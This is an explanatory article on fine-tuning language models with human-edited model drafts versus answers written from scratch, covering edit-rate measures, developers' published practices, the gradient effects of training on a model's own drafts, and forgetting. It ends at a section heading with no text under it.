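# Human-edited model outputs as fine-tuning demonstrations

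## Edited drafts and written demonstrations as training data

A human-edited model output is an answer that a language model drafted and a person then corrected. Developers fine-tune language models on these answers and on answers that people write from scratch. Both kinds are stored as a prompt paired with an answer, and a finished dataset often doesn't show which method produced each one. Anyone commissioning new data or judging an existing dataset needs to know what difference the method makes.

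Before any fine-tuning, a language model has learned to continue the kind of text found on the internet. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, since web pages contain both. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next word of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the usual first step toward following instructions. Developers collect demonstrations, each a prompt paired with an answer for the model to imitate, and train the model further to make those answers more probable.

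The model handles an answer as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training lowers the average negative logarithm of their probabilities, as a recent textbook, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), sets out. In symbols:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(-\ln p_\theta(a_i \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})\bigr)$$

Here $q$ is the prompt, and $a_1$ to $a_n$ are the $n$ tokens of the answer. The term $p_\theta(\dots)$ is the probability that the model, with its current parameters $\theta$, gives to token $i$ after the prompt and the earlier part of the answer. A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, while one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. The prompt supplies context but no training signal of its own. The formula applies the same rule to words the model drafted and words a person typed in their place.

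SFT sets can be small. The same textbook cites Zhou and colleagues' finding that 1,000 carefully curated examples can match 50,000 noisy ones. In a set that small, how people produce each answer matters a good deal.

### One prompt, two demonstrations

A written demonstration is a response that a person writes after seeing only the prompt. For example, if the prompt asks how to boil an egg so that the yolk stays soft, a contractor might type, "Six minutes in boiling water, then straight under the cold tap."

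A second contractor, the editor, sees the prompt and the model's draft answer, which reads, "Great question! Boil the egg in cold water for ten minutes, then peel it." Ten minutes gives a hard yolk, the cold water is in the wrong step, and the opening adds nothing. The editor returns an edited draft: "Boil the egg for about six minutes, then peel it in cold water."

A cook could use either answer. The edited one keeps the draft's structure, with an order to boil and an order to peel joined by a comma. The written one is a fragment without a main verb, and an editor starting from that draft would have had little reason to write it that way. The draft was some help, though, because it mentions peeling, which the writer forgot.

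### How much the editor changed

The usual way to measure the size of an edit comes from machine translation, where researchers were counting editors' keystrokes as early as 1994. *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation* (Snover, Dorr and colleagues, 2006) defines the translation edit rate (TER) as the smallest number of edits that turns a machine's output into a reference text, divided by the length of the reference. Inserting, deleting or substituting one word counts as one edit, as does moving a run of words to another place. Punctuation marks count as words, and correcting a wrong capital counts as an edit.

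For the egg, the shortest route from draft to edited draft is this:

| Edit | Words | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "Great", "question", "!" | 3 |
| Shift | "in cold water", from after "egg" to after "it" | 1 |
| Insertion | "about" | 1 |
| Substitution | "six" for "ten" | 1 |
| Total | | 6 |

The edited draft has thirteen words, a comma and a full stop, fifteen items in all. The edit rate is 6/15, or 40%.

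The edit rate depends heavily on counting a moved phrase as a single shift. Without shifts, moving the three words "in cold water" would take three deletions and three insertions, and the rate would be 11/15, or 73%. Snover and colleagues themselves called it "somewhat arbitrary" to count every shift as one edit, whatever its length or distance. They were scoring single sentences, but in a long chatbot answer, moving a whole paragraph would count the same as moving a comma.

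The count also doesn't measure how important an edit is. Replacing "ten" with "six" keeps the yolk from overcooking, but it counts as one edit, while deleting the greeting counts as three. An editor who made only that replacement would score 1/17, about 6%.

When the reference is a human edit of the draft itself, the measure is called HTER, for human-targeted TER. Snover and colleagues compared TER and HTER on 100 sentences from an Arabic-to-English evaluation, using the output of two translation systems. The systems' average edit rate was 49.6% against four independent human translations and 33.5% against an edited version of their own output, so about a third of the apparent error was only a difference in wording. For the same reason, the distance between a draft and an independently written demonstration is a poor guide to how much was wrong with the draft.

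Anyone who receives an edit rate from a supplier should ask what the denominator is. Snover and colleagues divided even their HTER counts by the length of the independent translations, because "crafty annotators" could otherwise improve their scores by writing longer translations. Fine-tuning data rarely comes with an independent reference, so the length of the edited draft is used instead, as in the egg example. Dividing by the original draft's seventeen items in that example would give 35%, and leaving out punctuation would give 38%.

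Instructions to the editors can matter more than any of this. Snover and colleagues coached their four annotators on which changes TER counts and how to minimize them. Editors without that incentive, they noted, do whatever is easiest, such as pasting in an existing translation, which leads to much higher scores. Other annotators then checked the results without seeing the system output and changed another 0.63 words per sentence on average, mostly to fix errors in verb agreement or tense that the first group had missed. A low edit rate can therefore mean either that the draft was good or that the editor stopped too soon.

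Edits to a model's draft range from only correcting errors to recasting sentences, reordering material or adding to it until hardly any of the draft remains. There is no agreed edit rate at which editing becomes writing. *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), an open dataset from NVIDIA, excludes drafts that most annotators rated perfectly helpful, because nobody could meaningfully improve them, and drafts that most rated not helpful, because they needed a complete rewrite.

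That left 14,461 drafts with edits. Their average length rose from 1,643 characters to 1,813, and programming answers account for all of that growth. They gained 782 characters on average, probably through added comments, explanations and edge cases, while general answers gained 34 and multilingual ones lost 91. These small averages don't show that the editing was light. The change in length among general answers had a standard deviation of 758 characters, so many editors were adding or cutting whole paragraphs. Length differences also miss any edit that replaced text with new text of the same length.

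### Choosing a draft, and letting a model revise it

People can also improve training data by picking the best of two or more drafts. The developer then trains either on the chosen draft as a demonstration or on the comparison itself. Suppose a second egg draft had given the right time but left "in cold water" where it was. Choosing it would have fixed the yolk but kept the odd instruction. Editing, unlike choosing, can add something that no draft contained.

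Starting from a model's draft is less of a handicap when the draft is good. *Command A* (2025), a paper from the language-model company Cohere, describes a procedure in which several specialised models answer the same prompt and a reward model, trained to predict human ratings, selects the best answer. In human evaluations, Cohere found that models can produce answers as good as or better than the human-written reference answers in many multilingual datasets. It also found synthetic training data better than human-written data for mathematics. So the case for having a person write or edit answers differs from task to task.

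A model can also revise a draft, sometimes with the help of a critique. The resulting data has the same form as human editing data, with a text before and a text after, and its edit rate can be computed in the same way. Cohere's translation team used this method in *North Small Translate* (2026), reasoning that human post-edits are scarce and hard to scale. One system drafted a translation, a stronger language model post-edited it, and the team kept the pair only if an automatic quality score had increased. Because "edits" or "refined responses" in a dataset's description may come from a person or a model, it is worth checking which.

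### From labelers who write to annotators who correct

The best-documented early collection was made for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, chosen through a screening test, to write demonstrations of the behaviour they wanted. The supervised fine-tuning set held about 13,000 training prompts, some from users of OpenAI's interface and others written by the contractors. The first models needed contractor-written prompts because people did not often send plain instructions to GPT-3. When writing demonstrations, the contractors had to infer what the user wanted and skip prompts whose purpose was very unclear. They worked with model outputs only at the next stage, when they ranked four to nine outputs for each prompt and OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings. Presumably the base model's drafts were not worth editing because it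 did not reliably follow instructions.

For ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) had its trainers write both the user's and the assistant's sides of conversations, with access to "model-written suggestions" as they wrote. OpenAI then mixed these dialogues with the InstructGPT data. This method falls between writing and editing, because a trainer could ignore a suggestion, borrow a phrase from it or adopt nearly all of it. OpenAI did not publish how often each happened, and calling the dialogues human-written would be misleading for some of the answers.

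*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveys the public documentation for six families of models. According to the survey, Anthropic's annotators in 2022 chatted with a model, chose between two responses at each turn, and could edit one of them. For Llama 2 (2023), Meta still had annotators write answers themselves. The answers were to be "informative, truthful, relevant, clear and harmless", and content managers reviewed them before use. Meta used this collection in place of millions of examples from outside sources and stopped at 27,540 annotations. It stopped partly because it compared 180 human answers with samples from the fine-tuned model and was surprised to find that the samples were often just as good. Meta concluded that annotators could spend less time writing answers and more time comparing responses.

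For Llama 3 (2024), Meta added an editing step after the comparison. In the procedure Chalkidis quotes, annotators rank the responses, then either edit the chosen one directly or prompt the model with feedback to refine its own answer. Some prompts therefore have three ranked responses, with edited above chosen and chosen above rejected. The "edited" response may be written entirely by the model, revised at a person's request. These triples belonged to Meta's preference data, which is used for training on comparisons between answers. The SFT answers came largely from models.

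*Baichuan Alignment Technical Report* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes how Baichuan, a Chinese developer, used edited responses as training data. It sampled several responses to each prompt from models of different sizes, filtered them automatically to keep a range of quality, and had specialised annotators rank them. If the best response still fell short of the standard, the annotator had to modify it, and the result was added to both the SFT and the preference data. Annotators sometimes used a language model's critique to guide their corrections. In other cases, people only listed the typical defects in a sample, and a language model then searched for those defects and rewrote the answers automatically.

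For expert and creative tasks, Lin and colleagues considered it "unrealistic and uneconomical" to expect good answers from annotators every time. They collected strong existing human texts, such as exemplary essays and popular posts, and had a language model generate prompts that those texts would answer, rather than using drafts. The resulting demonstrations are entirely human-written, though the texts were written before the prompts.

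*Command A*, from Cohere, gives the fullest recent account of editing for SFT. For instruction-following, the model produces two completions for each prompt at different temperatures, a setting that controls how random the sampling is, and annotators rate both. If the ratings differ and the better completion did not get the top rating, the annotator improves it. The SFT datasets consist of these rewrites. The preference data also includes them, ranked alongside the original completions.

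The edited drafts therefore over-represent prompts on which the model does tolerably but not perfectly. Nobody edited a draft when the better one was already excellent, or when the two drafts tied, even if both were bad. The *HelpSteer3* exclusions skew the sample in the same direction. A fair comparison between edited drafts and written demonstrations would have to allow for this selection.

For harder multilingual work, such as long documents or tasks that require the model to call other software, Cohere had annotators both post-edit model responses and produce data manually. Cohere says post-editing helped with quantity and manual production with quality. It gives no measurements to support this, but the opinion has some value because it comes from people who ran both processes on one platform. Cohere also kept human-written completions for prompts on which its models failed to produce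 a good answer, since a draft is least useful to an editor in those cases.

Technical reports from 2026 give less attention to human-written answers. *Motif 3* (2026) describes an SFT corpus assembled mainly from selected datasets in NVIDIA's Nemotron family, with added collected and synthetic material. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes selecting reasoning trajectories (worked solutions) that reached a good result, including some that the model had found during earlier reinforcement learning. People may still have written or edited some of the material at an earlier stage. A laboratory that builds on a released dataset also takes on any writing and editing its makers did, often without a record of what was done to each answer.

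### What laboratories and suppliers disclose

None of these developers has published edit rates or the share of its SFT answers that began as drafts. Meta's phrase "a portion of our preference data" is about as exact as their disclosures get. Chalkidis graded the documentation of six model families on ten questions about objectives and data, and found high-quality information only in early releases of GPT, Claude and Llama. Later releases disclosed much less or nothing. The documentation for the newest models he examined, GPT-5 and Claude 4, did not explain whether or how human-collected data entered training. Commercial secrecy is one explanation. Chalkidis also suggests that developers now prefer to write about reasoning and new capabilities, that they may have nothing new to report about human feedback, and that model-generated data has taken over much of its role.

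Buyers of data are better placed than readers of technical reports to tell whether a demonstration was edited from a model's draft or written from scratch. Scale AI, a large supplier, documents an SFT task as a prompt, a model response and a human-written "optimal response", with an identifier for the model that produced the response and an extra annotation if somebody rewrote it. This format can be used for both edited drafts and new writing. The label "human-written" is weak evidence of new writing, because a contractor who can see the model's response while composing the optimal one is not working from scratch, even if they type every word. Contractors can also consult a chatbot privately, which is presumably one reason Wang and colleagues prohibited their annotators from using language models.

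A buyer who receives the model's draft along with the final answer can compute the edit rate for every item and see how many answers hardly differ from the draft. If the supplier delivers only the final answers, the buyer cannot check this.

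## What fine-tuning on an edited draft changes in the model

Most of the words in an edited draft usually come from the model. Under ideal conditions, the effects of these kept words on training cancel out at first, and the model learns only from what the editor changed. Real projects depart from those conditions in several ways, and some of these departures can change the model more than the edits do.

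### Why unedited drafts cancel out

The SFT loss summed over the tokens of an answer $a$ is $-\ln p_\theta(a \mid q)$, because the token probabilities multiply to give the probability of the whole answer. Each training step moves the parameters $\theta$ slightly along the gradient $\nabla_\theta \ln p_\theta(a \mid q)$, the direction in which the answer's log-probability rises fastest.

Suppose the answer is an unedited draft $d$ from the same model, sampled at temperature 1. At that setting the model picks each token with exactly the probability it assigns to it. Averaged over all the drafts the model might produce, the gradient is

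$$\mathbb{E}_d\bigl[\nabla_\theta \ln p_\theta(d \mid q)\bigr] = \sum_d p_\theta(d \mid q)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(d \mid q)}{p_\theta(d \mid q)} = \nabla_\theta \sum_d p_\theta(d \mid q) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The probabilities of all possible drafts sum to one whatever the model's parameters are, so the drafts' effects on the parameters cancel on average. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) derive the same result for a single token in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*.

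Now let $e$ be the text the editor returns. Training on edited drafts follows the average gradient of $\ln p_\theta(e \mid q)$, and subtracting a quantity whose average is zero doesn't change it:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\nabla_\theta \ln p_\theta(e \mid q)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\nabla_\theta \ln p_\theta(e \mid q) - \nabla_\theta \ln p_\theta(d \mid q)\bigr]$$

The first update therefore makes the edit more likely and the draft it replaced less likely. Where the editor changed nothing, the two effects cancel. Preference optimization does something similar explicitly, by training on both texts, whereas this update uses only the edit.

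Fine-tuning makes the model less likely to produce the kinds of draft that editors reject because it trains on the drafts they left unchanged. If editors change a fifth of the drafts, the other four fifths are no longer a fair sample of the model's output, because they lack the kinds of draft that editors tend to change. A team that discards unchanged drafts because they "teach nothing" loses this half of the training signal.

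The cancellation also requires every token to carry the same weight. Some training code instead averages each answer's loss over its length, $n$ tokens. The average gradient of unedited drafts then becomes the gradient of the expected value of $1/n$, which favours shorter answers. Dividing by the number of tokens in the whole batch avoids nearly all of this bias.

### A phrase that editors delete

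The following example uses invented numbers and assumes a full fit, meaning that a phrase appears exactly as often in the trained model's outputs as in its demonstrations.

A model opens 70% of its answers with "Certainly!" and the rest with one other opening. Editors delete "Certainly!" from 20% of the drafts that have it and never add it. People writing from scratch open 10% of their answers with it.

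| Source of the demonstrations | Drafts with the phrase | Model after training |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts at temperature 1, edited | 70% | 56% |
| Drafts at temperature 0.5, edited | 84% | 68% |
| Greedy drafts, edited | 100% | 80% |
| Written from scratch | none used | 10% |

Fine-tuning on edited drafts can make a model use a phrase more often, even if every edit to the phrase removes it. If a model opens 70% of its responses with "Certainly!", greedy drafting puts the phrase in every draft, because it always takes the most likely token. If editors then remove it from a fifth of those drafts, 80% still contain it, and the model learns to use it more than before. Sampling at temperature 0.5 squares each probability and rescales, which raises the phrase's share of drafts from 70% to 84%, and the same rate of editing brings it back to just below 70%. At that rate, the phrase becomes more common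 under any sampling method that puts it in more than 87.5% of drafts.

The first training step already moves the model in these directions. With two options, the gradient of the average log-likelihood with respect to one option's log-odds is that option's share of the demonstrations minus its current share in the model. This is −0.14 for edited drafts sampled at temperature 1, +0.10 for edited greedy drafts and −0.60 for written demonstrations. It is zero for unedited drafts sampled at temperature 1, because the option's share is 0.70 in both the drafts and the model.

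Repeating the process helps only if the drafts are sampled rather than decoded greedily. If the team draws new drafts at temperature 1 from each newly trained model, and editors keep deleting a fifth of the phrase's occurrences, its rate takes nine rounds to fall below the writers' 10%. With greedy decoding, the rate stays at 80% in every round.

### When drafts no longer cancel

The sampling settings used to generate a model's training outputs can change the model considerably, even when nobody edits those outputs. Zhang, Bai and colleagues had Qwen3-30B-Instruct write one solution to each of about 10,000 competitive programming problems, then fine-tuned it on those solutions without checking whether they were right. The model then solved 55.3% of LiveCodeBench v6 problems at the first attempt, up from 42.4%. Without fine-tuning, changing the sampling temperature only moved its score between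 41.3% and 43.5%.

The gain came from truncating the token choices and changing the temperature during sampling. Truncation kept unlikely tokens out of the data, and training then pushed their probabilities toward zero. A temperature above 1 teaches the model to spread its probability more evenly over the remaining tokens, while a temperature below 1 teaches it to concentrate that probability. In a stress test at temperature 2 without truncation, about 62% of the outputs contained no usable code, but the trained model still reached 48.1%.

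These results are for code, and the effect on conversational answers may differ. But they mean that an improvement after training on edited drafts doesn't show that the editors improved anything. Anyone judging such a dataset needs to know the drafts' temperature and truncation settings as well as the edit rate.

When another model wrote the draft, the effects of training on the kept words don't cancel out, and the model learns to imitate that other model, whether or not anyone intended it. Edited drafts from an older version of the model raise the same problem, to a degree that depends on how far the newer version has moved from the older one. A LessWrong post, *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities*, reports that training several student models on other models' answers to the Alpaca chat prompts often reduced their capabilities. The post tentatively attributes this to an unfamiliar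 reasoning style that the student uses badly. A small amount of training to restore the original style recovered most of the loss.

A stronger model is not necessarily a better source of fine-tuning data. In *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on internal documents and mixed in chat answers to preserve the model's conversational ability. Answers sampled from Qwen3-8B itself preserved it better than answers from the larger Qwen3-32B.

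### Discarding drafts as a form of reinforcement learning

Many teams drop some drafts before or after editing. If $K_\theta(q)$ is the probability that a draft for prompt $q$ survives the selection, the kept drafts have the average gradient

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\nabla_\theta \ln p_\theta(d \mid q) \,\big|\, \text{kept}\bigr] = \nabla_\theta \ln K_\theta(q)$$

The first update therefore makes the model more likely to produce drafts that pass the selection, as reinforcement learning would with a reward of 1 for a kept draft and 0 for a discarded one. *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) shows that, with sparse rewards of this kind, SFT on the curated data maximizes a lower bound on the reinforcement learning objective.

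One way to derive such a bound starts from the fact that $x \ge 1 + \ln x$ for any positive $x$. With $p_0$ for the model that produced the drafts and $R(d)$ for the reward, which is never negative,

$$\mathbb{E}_{d\sim p_\theta}[R(d)] = \mathbb{E}_{d\sim p_0}\!\left[R(d)\,\frac{p_\theta(d)}{p_0(d)}\right] \ge \mathbb{E}_{d\sim p_0}\!\left[R(d)\left(1+\ln\frac{p_\theta(d)}{p_0(d)}\right)\right]$$

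Training can change only one part of the right side, the log-probability of the rewarded drafts, which is the SFT objective. The two sides are equal when $p_\theta$ and $p_0$ are the same model, and the gap can widen as training moves $p_\theta$ away from $p_0$. Qin and Springenberg tighten the bound by reweighting the examples during training, and report 66.7% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition with this variant.

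According to *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), training without negative examples favors keeping the model close to the source of its training data, and the model can improve only a limited amount before new samples are needed.

For edited drafts, the direction of this hidden reward depends on how the drafts were selected. Discarding hopeless drafts rewards the model for avoiding them, but the selection rules behind *HelpSteer3* and Cohere's rewrites also excluded the best drafts. When applied to a model's own drafts, a rule like this rewards answers that are good but not excellent, and the edits have to offset that effect before they improve anything. Keeping excellent drafts in the training set, unedited, removes the problem.

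Selection can also exaggerate an edit. In the "Certainly!" example, if a team trained only on the answers whose opening an editor had changed, none of the demonstrations would contain the phrase, and a model that fit them fully would use it in 0% of its answers.

### Later steps and repeated epochs

The cancellation is exact only for the first update. After that, the model is no longer the version that generated the drafts, and the average gradient of the unedited drafts pulls it back toward that version. Thinking Machines used this effect deliberately in the internal-documents experiment. Training Qwen3-8B on documents alone cut its score on IF-eval, a test of instruction following, from 85% to 45%. When the model's own chat answers made up 30% of the training mix, the score fell only to 79%.

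Training on a model's own drafts is neutral only on average, so individual batches can still change the model. If a model opens with "Certainly!" 70% of the time, only about 27% of batches of ten drafts will have exactly seven that open that way. The remaining batches make the phrase slightly more or less likely. These shifts don't reliably cancel out, because each one changes the model to which the next is applied.

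Thinking Machines tested the extreme case of unedited drafts by fine-tuning Qwen3-32B only on its own temperature-1 answers. Instruction following declined at every practical learning rate. The company suggests that batch noise may be the cause. Fine-tuning on nearly unedited drafts could therefore also harm a model.

The effect of fine-tuning depends a good deal on how aggressively the developer trains. Nie (2026), in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, fine-tuned a model with 0.6 billion parameters on school mathematics problems. A mild run raised its mathematics score from 44.8% to 51.2% with almost no loss on two other tests. An aggressive run, with five epochs and a high learning rate, cut the mathematics score to 42.0% and the general knowledge score from 43.6% to 36.4%. These results show that SFT need not cause forgetting, but they come from one small model and one training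 task, so they can't establish safe settings for large models.

### Unchanged words after an edit

A word the editor leaves unchanged can still teach the model something new, because the model learns each token in the context of everything before it. Nie calls that context a state and argues that the choice of states matters as much as the training signal. If an editor replaces "ten minutes" with "six minutes" and leaves the next sentence alone, the model sampled that sentence after "ten" but now has to predict it after "six", so the cancellation fails for these words. Training teaches the model to continue after the correction as it did after the mistake.

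An edit to one step should often change the steps that follow, though not always. Changing how long an egg boils, for example, doesn't change how to peel it. In *InT*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of correcting a step in mathematics, where a model made the corrections instead of a person. The model compared its failed solution with a reference solution, found the first wrong step and proposed a replacement for only that step. On 334 problems that the model had failed in 128 attempts, continuing from the original wrong step led to a correct answer within 32 tries for 29 problems, while continuing from the corrected step did so for 80.

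They then tried several ways of fine-tuning on the corrections, using 235 other problems:

| Text included in training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Text before the error, and the correction | 202 |
| The correction only | 162 |
| Text before the error, the correction, and a continuation | 111 |

Training on the kept text before the error was useful. Yang and colleagues had expected this, because a model that doesn't learn the earlier steps may take a different route and never reach the point where the correction applies. Training on the continuation was harmful, even though the model had sampled it afresh after the correction. They attribute the harm to the model later exploring a less varied set of solutions.

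The experiment didn't test text carried over from the original draft, which a human editor usually leaves in place. That text would presumably fit the correction less well than a fresh continuation does. The experiment also prepared the model for reinforcement learning on very hard problems, where variety is valuable, so the damage could be smaller for ordinary chat answers.

### Where the loss falls

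Suppose an edited draft has 100 tokens, and the model gives probability 0.9 to each of the 90 kept tokens and 0.01 to each of the 10 edited ones. The kept tokens contribute $90 \times 0.105$, or about 9.5 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). The edited tokens contribute $10 \times 4.605$, or about 46 nats, which is 83% of the total loss.

The imbalance between kept and edited tokens is smaller in the update than in the loss. Training raises the correct token's score in proportion to one minus its probability. These contributions total $90 \times 0.1 = 9$ for the kept tokens and $10 \times 0.99 = 9.9$ for the edited ones. The difference is larger over many answers, because contributions from kept tokens mostly cancel, as the gradient identity predicts, while those from edited tokens add up if editors keep making the same kind of change.

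Text from outside the model, like an edited draft, contains mostly predictable tokens and a few outliers. *Towards On-Policy SFT* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared dataset answers with several models' own answers to the same problems. Most tokens in the dataset answers were about as predictable as those in the models' answers, because grammar determines so many of them. The mismatch came from a small number of outliers, often conjunctions and transitional words that mark a style. A demonstration written from scratch therefore probably differs from an edited draft mainly in how many of these outliers it has.

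Low probability alone doesn't identify an outlier. *Towards On-Policy SFT* scores each token by adding the model's entropy, its average surprise at that point, to the token's log-probability:

$$\varphi = \ln p(x) + H$$

For text the model sampled itself, the score averages zero. If an editor inserts a token with probability 0.01, its score depends on how the model distributes the remaining 0.99. When the editor picks one of 100 adjectives to which the model gives equal probability, the entropy is 4.6 and the score is zero, because any of them would have been equally surprising. When the editor replaces a word to which the model gave all of the remaining 0.99, the entropy is only about 0.06 and the score is −4.5.

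A human reader's judgment of whether a text resembles the model's own writing is a poor substitute for this measurement. When Zhang, Liu and colleagues prompted models to rewrite reference answers in the models' own style, the results could look right to a reader and still differ statistically from what the model would write.

### Confident conflicts

In *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026) call tokens "confident conflicts" when the model is nearly certain of one word but the training target is another. At these tokens, the entropy of the model's prediction and the probability it gives the target are both low. They found a cluster of such tokens in SFT data and hardly any in text the model had sampled itself.

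To test whether tokens with low entropy and low probability cause forgetting, researchers excluded from the loss every token in the bottom 15% on both measures. They kept the rest of the training the same, and the usual decline on general tests nearly disappeared.

Their proposed method is gentler. It multiplies each token's loss by the model's entropy at that point, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so that conflicts count for little without vanishing. They trained three models on 19,000 mathematics answers and averaged each model's scores on three mathematics tests and three general ones:

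| Model | Mathematics before | After SFT | After the weighted method | General change, SFT | General change, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 68.3 | 69.4 | 69.3 | −4.6 | −1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 43.8 | 66.5 | 65.5 | −3.2 | −1.1 |
| GLM4-9B | 34.5 | 40.1 | 39.4 | −6.0 | −3.9 |

The first row shows that ordinary SFT gained about one point in mathematics but lost more than four elsewhere. Most of that loss came from one Chinese-language test of pronoun resolution, on which Qwen3-4B fell from 85.2 to 74.5. Training on medical questions and on using software tools produced the same pattern.

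When Diao and colleagues entirely removed the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy, those the model was most confident about, Qwen3-4B's mathematics score ended at 65.6, below its starting score. The model evidently needed to learn from some of those tokens.

They attribute the damage to the size of the gradient, but size can't fully explain it. In the two cases with probability 0.01 described earlier, the total pull on the scores is only about 40% stronger when the model is certain than when it is undecided. The direction of the pull differs more. A confident conflict pushes down one word that the model had learned to expect, and the model may rely on the same expectation in many other contexts.

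All the mathematics targets came from a larger model, Qwen3-235B, so applying these findings to human edits is an inference. It is plausible because editors often correct things the model was confident about but got wrong. In those cases, however, the edit is meant to conflict with the model's prediction. Diao and colleagues warn that their method can hinder corrections of outdated facts and preserve confident errors. If an editor changed "ten minutes" to "six minutes" and the model was certain of "ten", the method would weaken the training signal for "six".

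It would make more sense to reduce the conflicts that serve no purpose. Replacing a good word with a personal favourite may do the same kind of harm as correcting a fact, without improving the model. This is a reason to ask editors for the smallest change that corrects the fault.

### On-policy data and forgetting

On-policy text should contain few confident conflicts, so models trained on it should forget less. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) tested this with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on one task and measured how its accuracy on the other tasks changed. They compared SFT on correct answers from a larger Llama model with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model trains on fresh samples of its own. The table gives changes in percentage points; a negative loss is an improvement.

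| Model and task | SFT gain | SFT loss elsewhere | RL gain | RL loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instruction following | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

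RL also differs from SFT in other ways, so Chen and colleagues removed these differences one at a time. Dropping the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model made little difference in most cases. A simpler algorithm learned the tasks less well but caused similarly little forgetting. That left the on-policy samples as the most likely cause of the reduced forgetting.

They also fine-tuned models on their own correct answers. Sampling those answers once from the starting model still caused severe forgetting. Drawing new samples at the start of each epoch mostly prevented it, and accuracy on the trained task matched or exceeded that of ordinary SFT. The gradient identity helps explain this difference. For any given prompt, SFT on a model's own correct answers starts out in the same direction as reinforcement learning, so the harm has to come from later steps, when the samples no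 longer match the model.

Edited drafts collected in a single campaign resemble the training data in the setup where the model forgot. Collecting them in rounds, with new drafts from the latest model each time, should reduce forgetting. Chen and colleagues could check correctness automatically, but with human editors each round requires more paid work and delays training. A few large rounds might be a practical compromise, though these experiments didn't test this with human edits.

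Even a single round of edited drafts is probably closer to what the model would already write than demonstrations written from scratch. Yang and colleagues measured how likely several kinds of training text were under their starting model. Partial solutions with one corrected step were the most likely, followed by complete rewrites by the same model, then another model's answers. Reference solutions, some written by people and some by Gemini, were the least likely. Performance after fine-tuning followed roughly the same order, though the researchers note that this does not prove cause.

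Developers who already have written demonstrations can have a model rewrite them, rather than having people edit model outputs. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Patch the Distribution Mismatch*, trained a rewriting model to preserve the solution while using wording that the target model would find likely. For Llama-3.2-1B, SFT on the original mathematics answers raised the mathematics average by 24%, relative to its starting value, and lowered the general average by 17%. SFT on the rewritten answers raised the mathematics average by 22% and lowered the general average by 5%.

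Simply prompting the model to rewrite was less effective, with an 11% gain and a 13% loss. *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* suggests this is because a model that can see the reference answer writes differently from one that sees only the question. The same caution applies when a model revises drafts with a solution in front of it. Although the text comes from the right model, that model won't have the solution when it answers users.

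Being on-policy doesn't guarantee a good result either. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* examined models that learn from versions of themselves with access to extra information, such as a solution. Across five reasoning models, accuracy on competition mathematics fell by up to 17% in relative terms. Some of reinforcement learning's apparent advantage also comes from the amount and source of its data. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* reports that SFT generalized much better when it had as many correct solutions to learn from as reinforcement learning did, and that a carefully mixed dataset substantially outperformed one written entirely by a larger model.

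## Time spent and model quality when editing replaces writing

Correcting a draft should take less time than writing an answer, and models seem to learn more easily from text close to their own. It is harder to establish whether a team that switches from writing to editing ends up with an equally good model. The experiments that come closest to testing this each leave out part of the comparison. One timed people both writing and editing but trained no model on written answers. Another trained models on both written and edited answers, but GPT-4 did the editing instead of people.

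### An hour of an annotator's time

Occhipinti, Marchi and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning with HED-IT*, built a dataset of Italian dialogues from machine-supplied drafts. Some drafts were excerpts from film scripts, some were ChatGPT's rewrites of such excerpts, and the rest were dialogues that ChatGPT wrote from a prompt. Two native speakers, both master's students in computational linguistics, threw out 23% of the 9,301 drafts and ended with 7,197 dialogues. One annotator also wrote some dialogues from scratch, for comparison:

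| Output per hour | Written from scratch | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogues | 17 | 39 |
| Turns | 158 | 381 |
| Tokens | 1,695 | 6,627 |

Editing produced 2.3 times as many dialogues per hour as writing, and 3.9 times as many tokens. The token figure overstates the advantage of editing because the model supplied many of those tokens. Dividing tokens by dialogues gives an average of about 100 tokens per written dialogue and 170 per edited one, with nearly the same number of turns. The annotator's own turns were much shorter than the edited ones, so the two methods differed in output as well as speed. These hourly rates come from one person and could easily differ for somebody else.

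The editors changed 95% of the dialogues that ChatGPT wrote from a prompt, but left 52% of the turns untouched. They deleted 19% of the turns and edited 29%, with an HTER of 36% on the edited ones. Much of this editing followed from the guidelines, which told them to cut repeated phrases, constant agreement and thanks, and to reword stock endings. The film excerpts were much less usable, and editors discarded 56% of them, mostly because the dialogue made no sense without the picture.

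Readers rated 208 of the ChatGPT dialogues before and after editing. On a five-point scale for how likely a machine was to have written the text, the average fell from 3.30 to 2.88. Understandability rose from 4.05 to 4.18.

### What the HED-IT models learned

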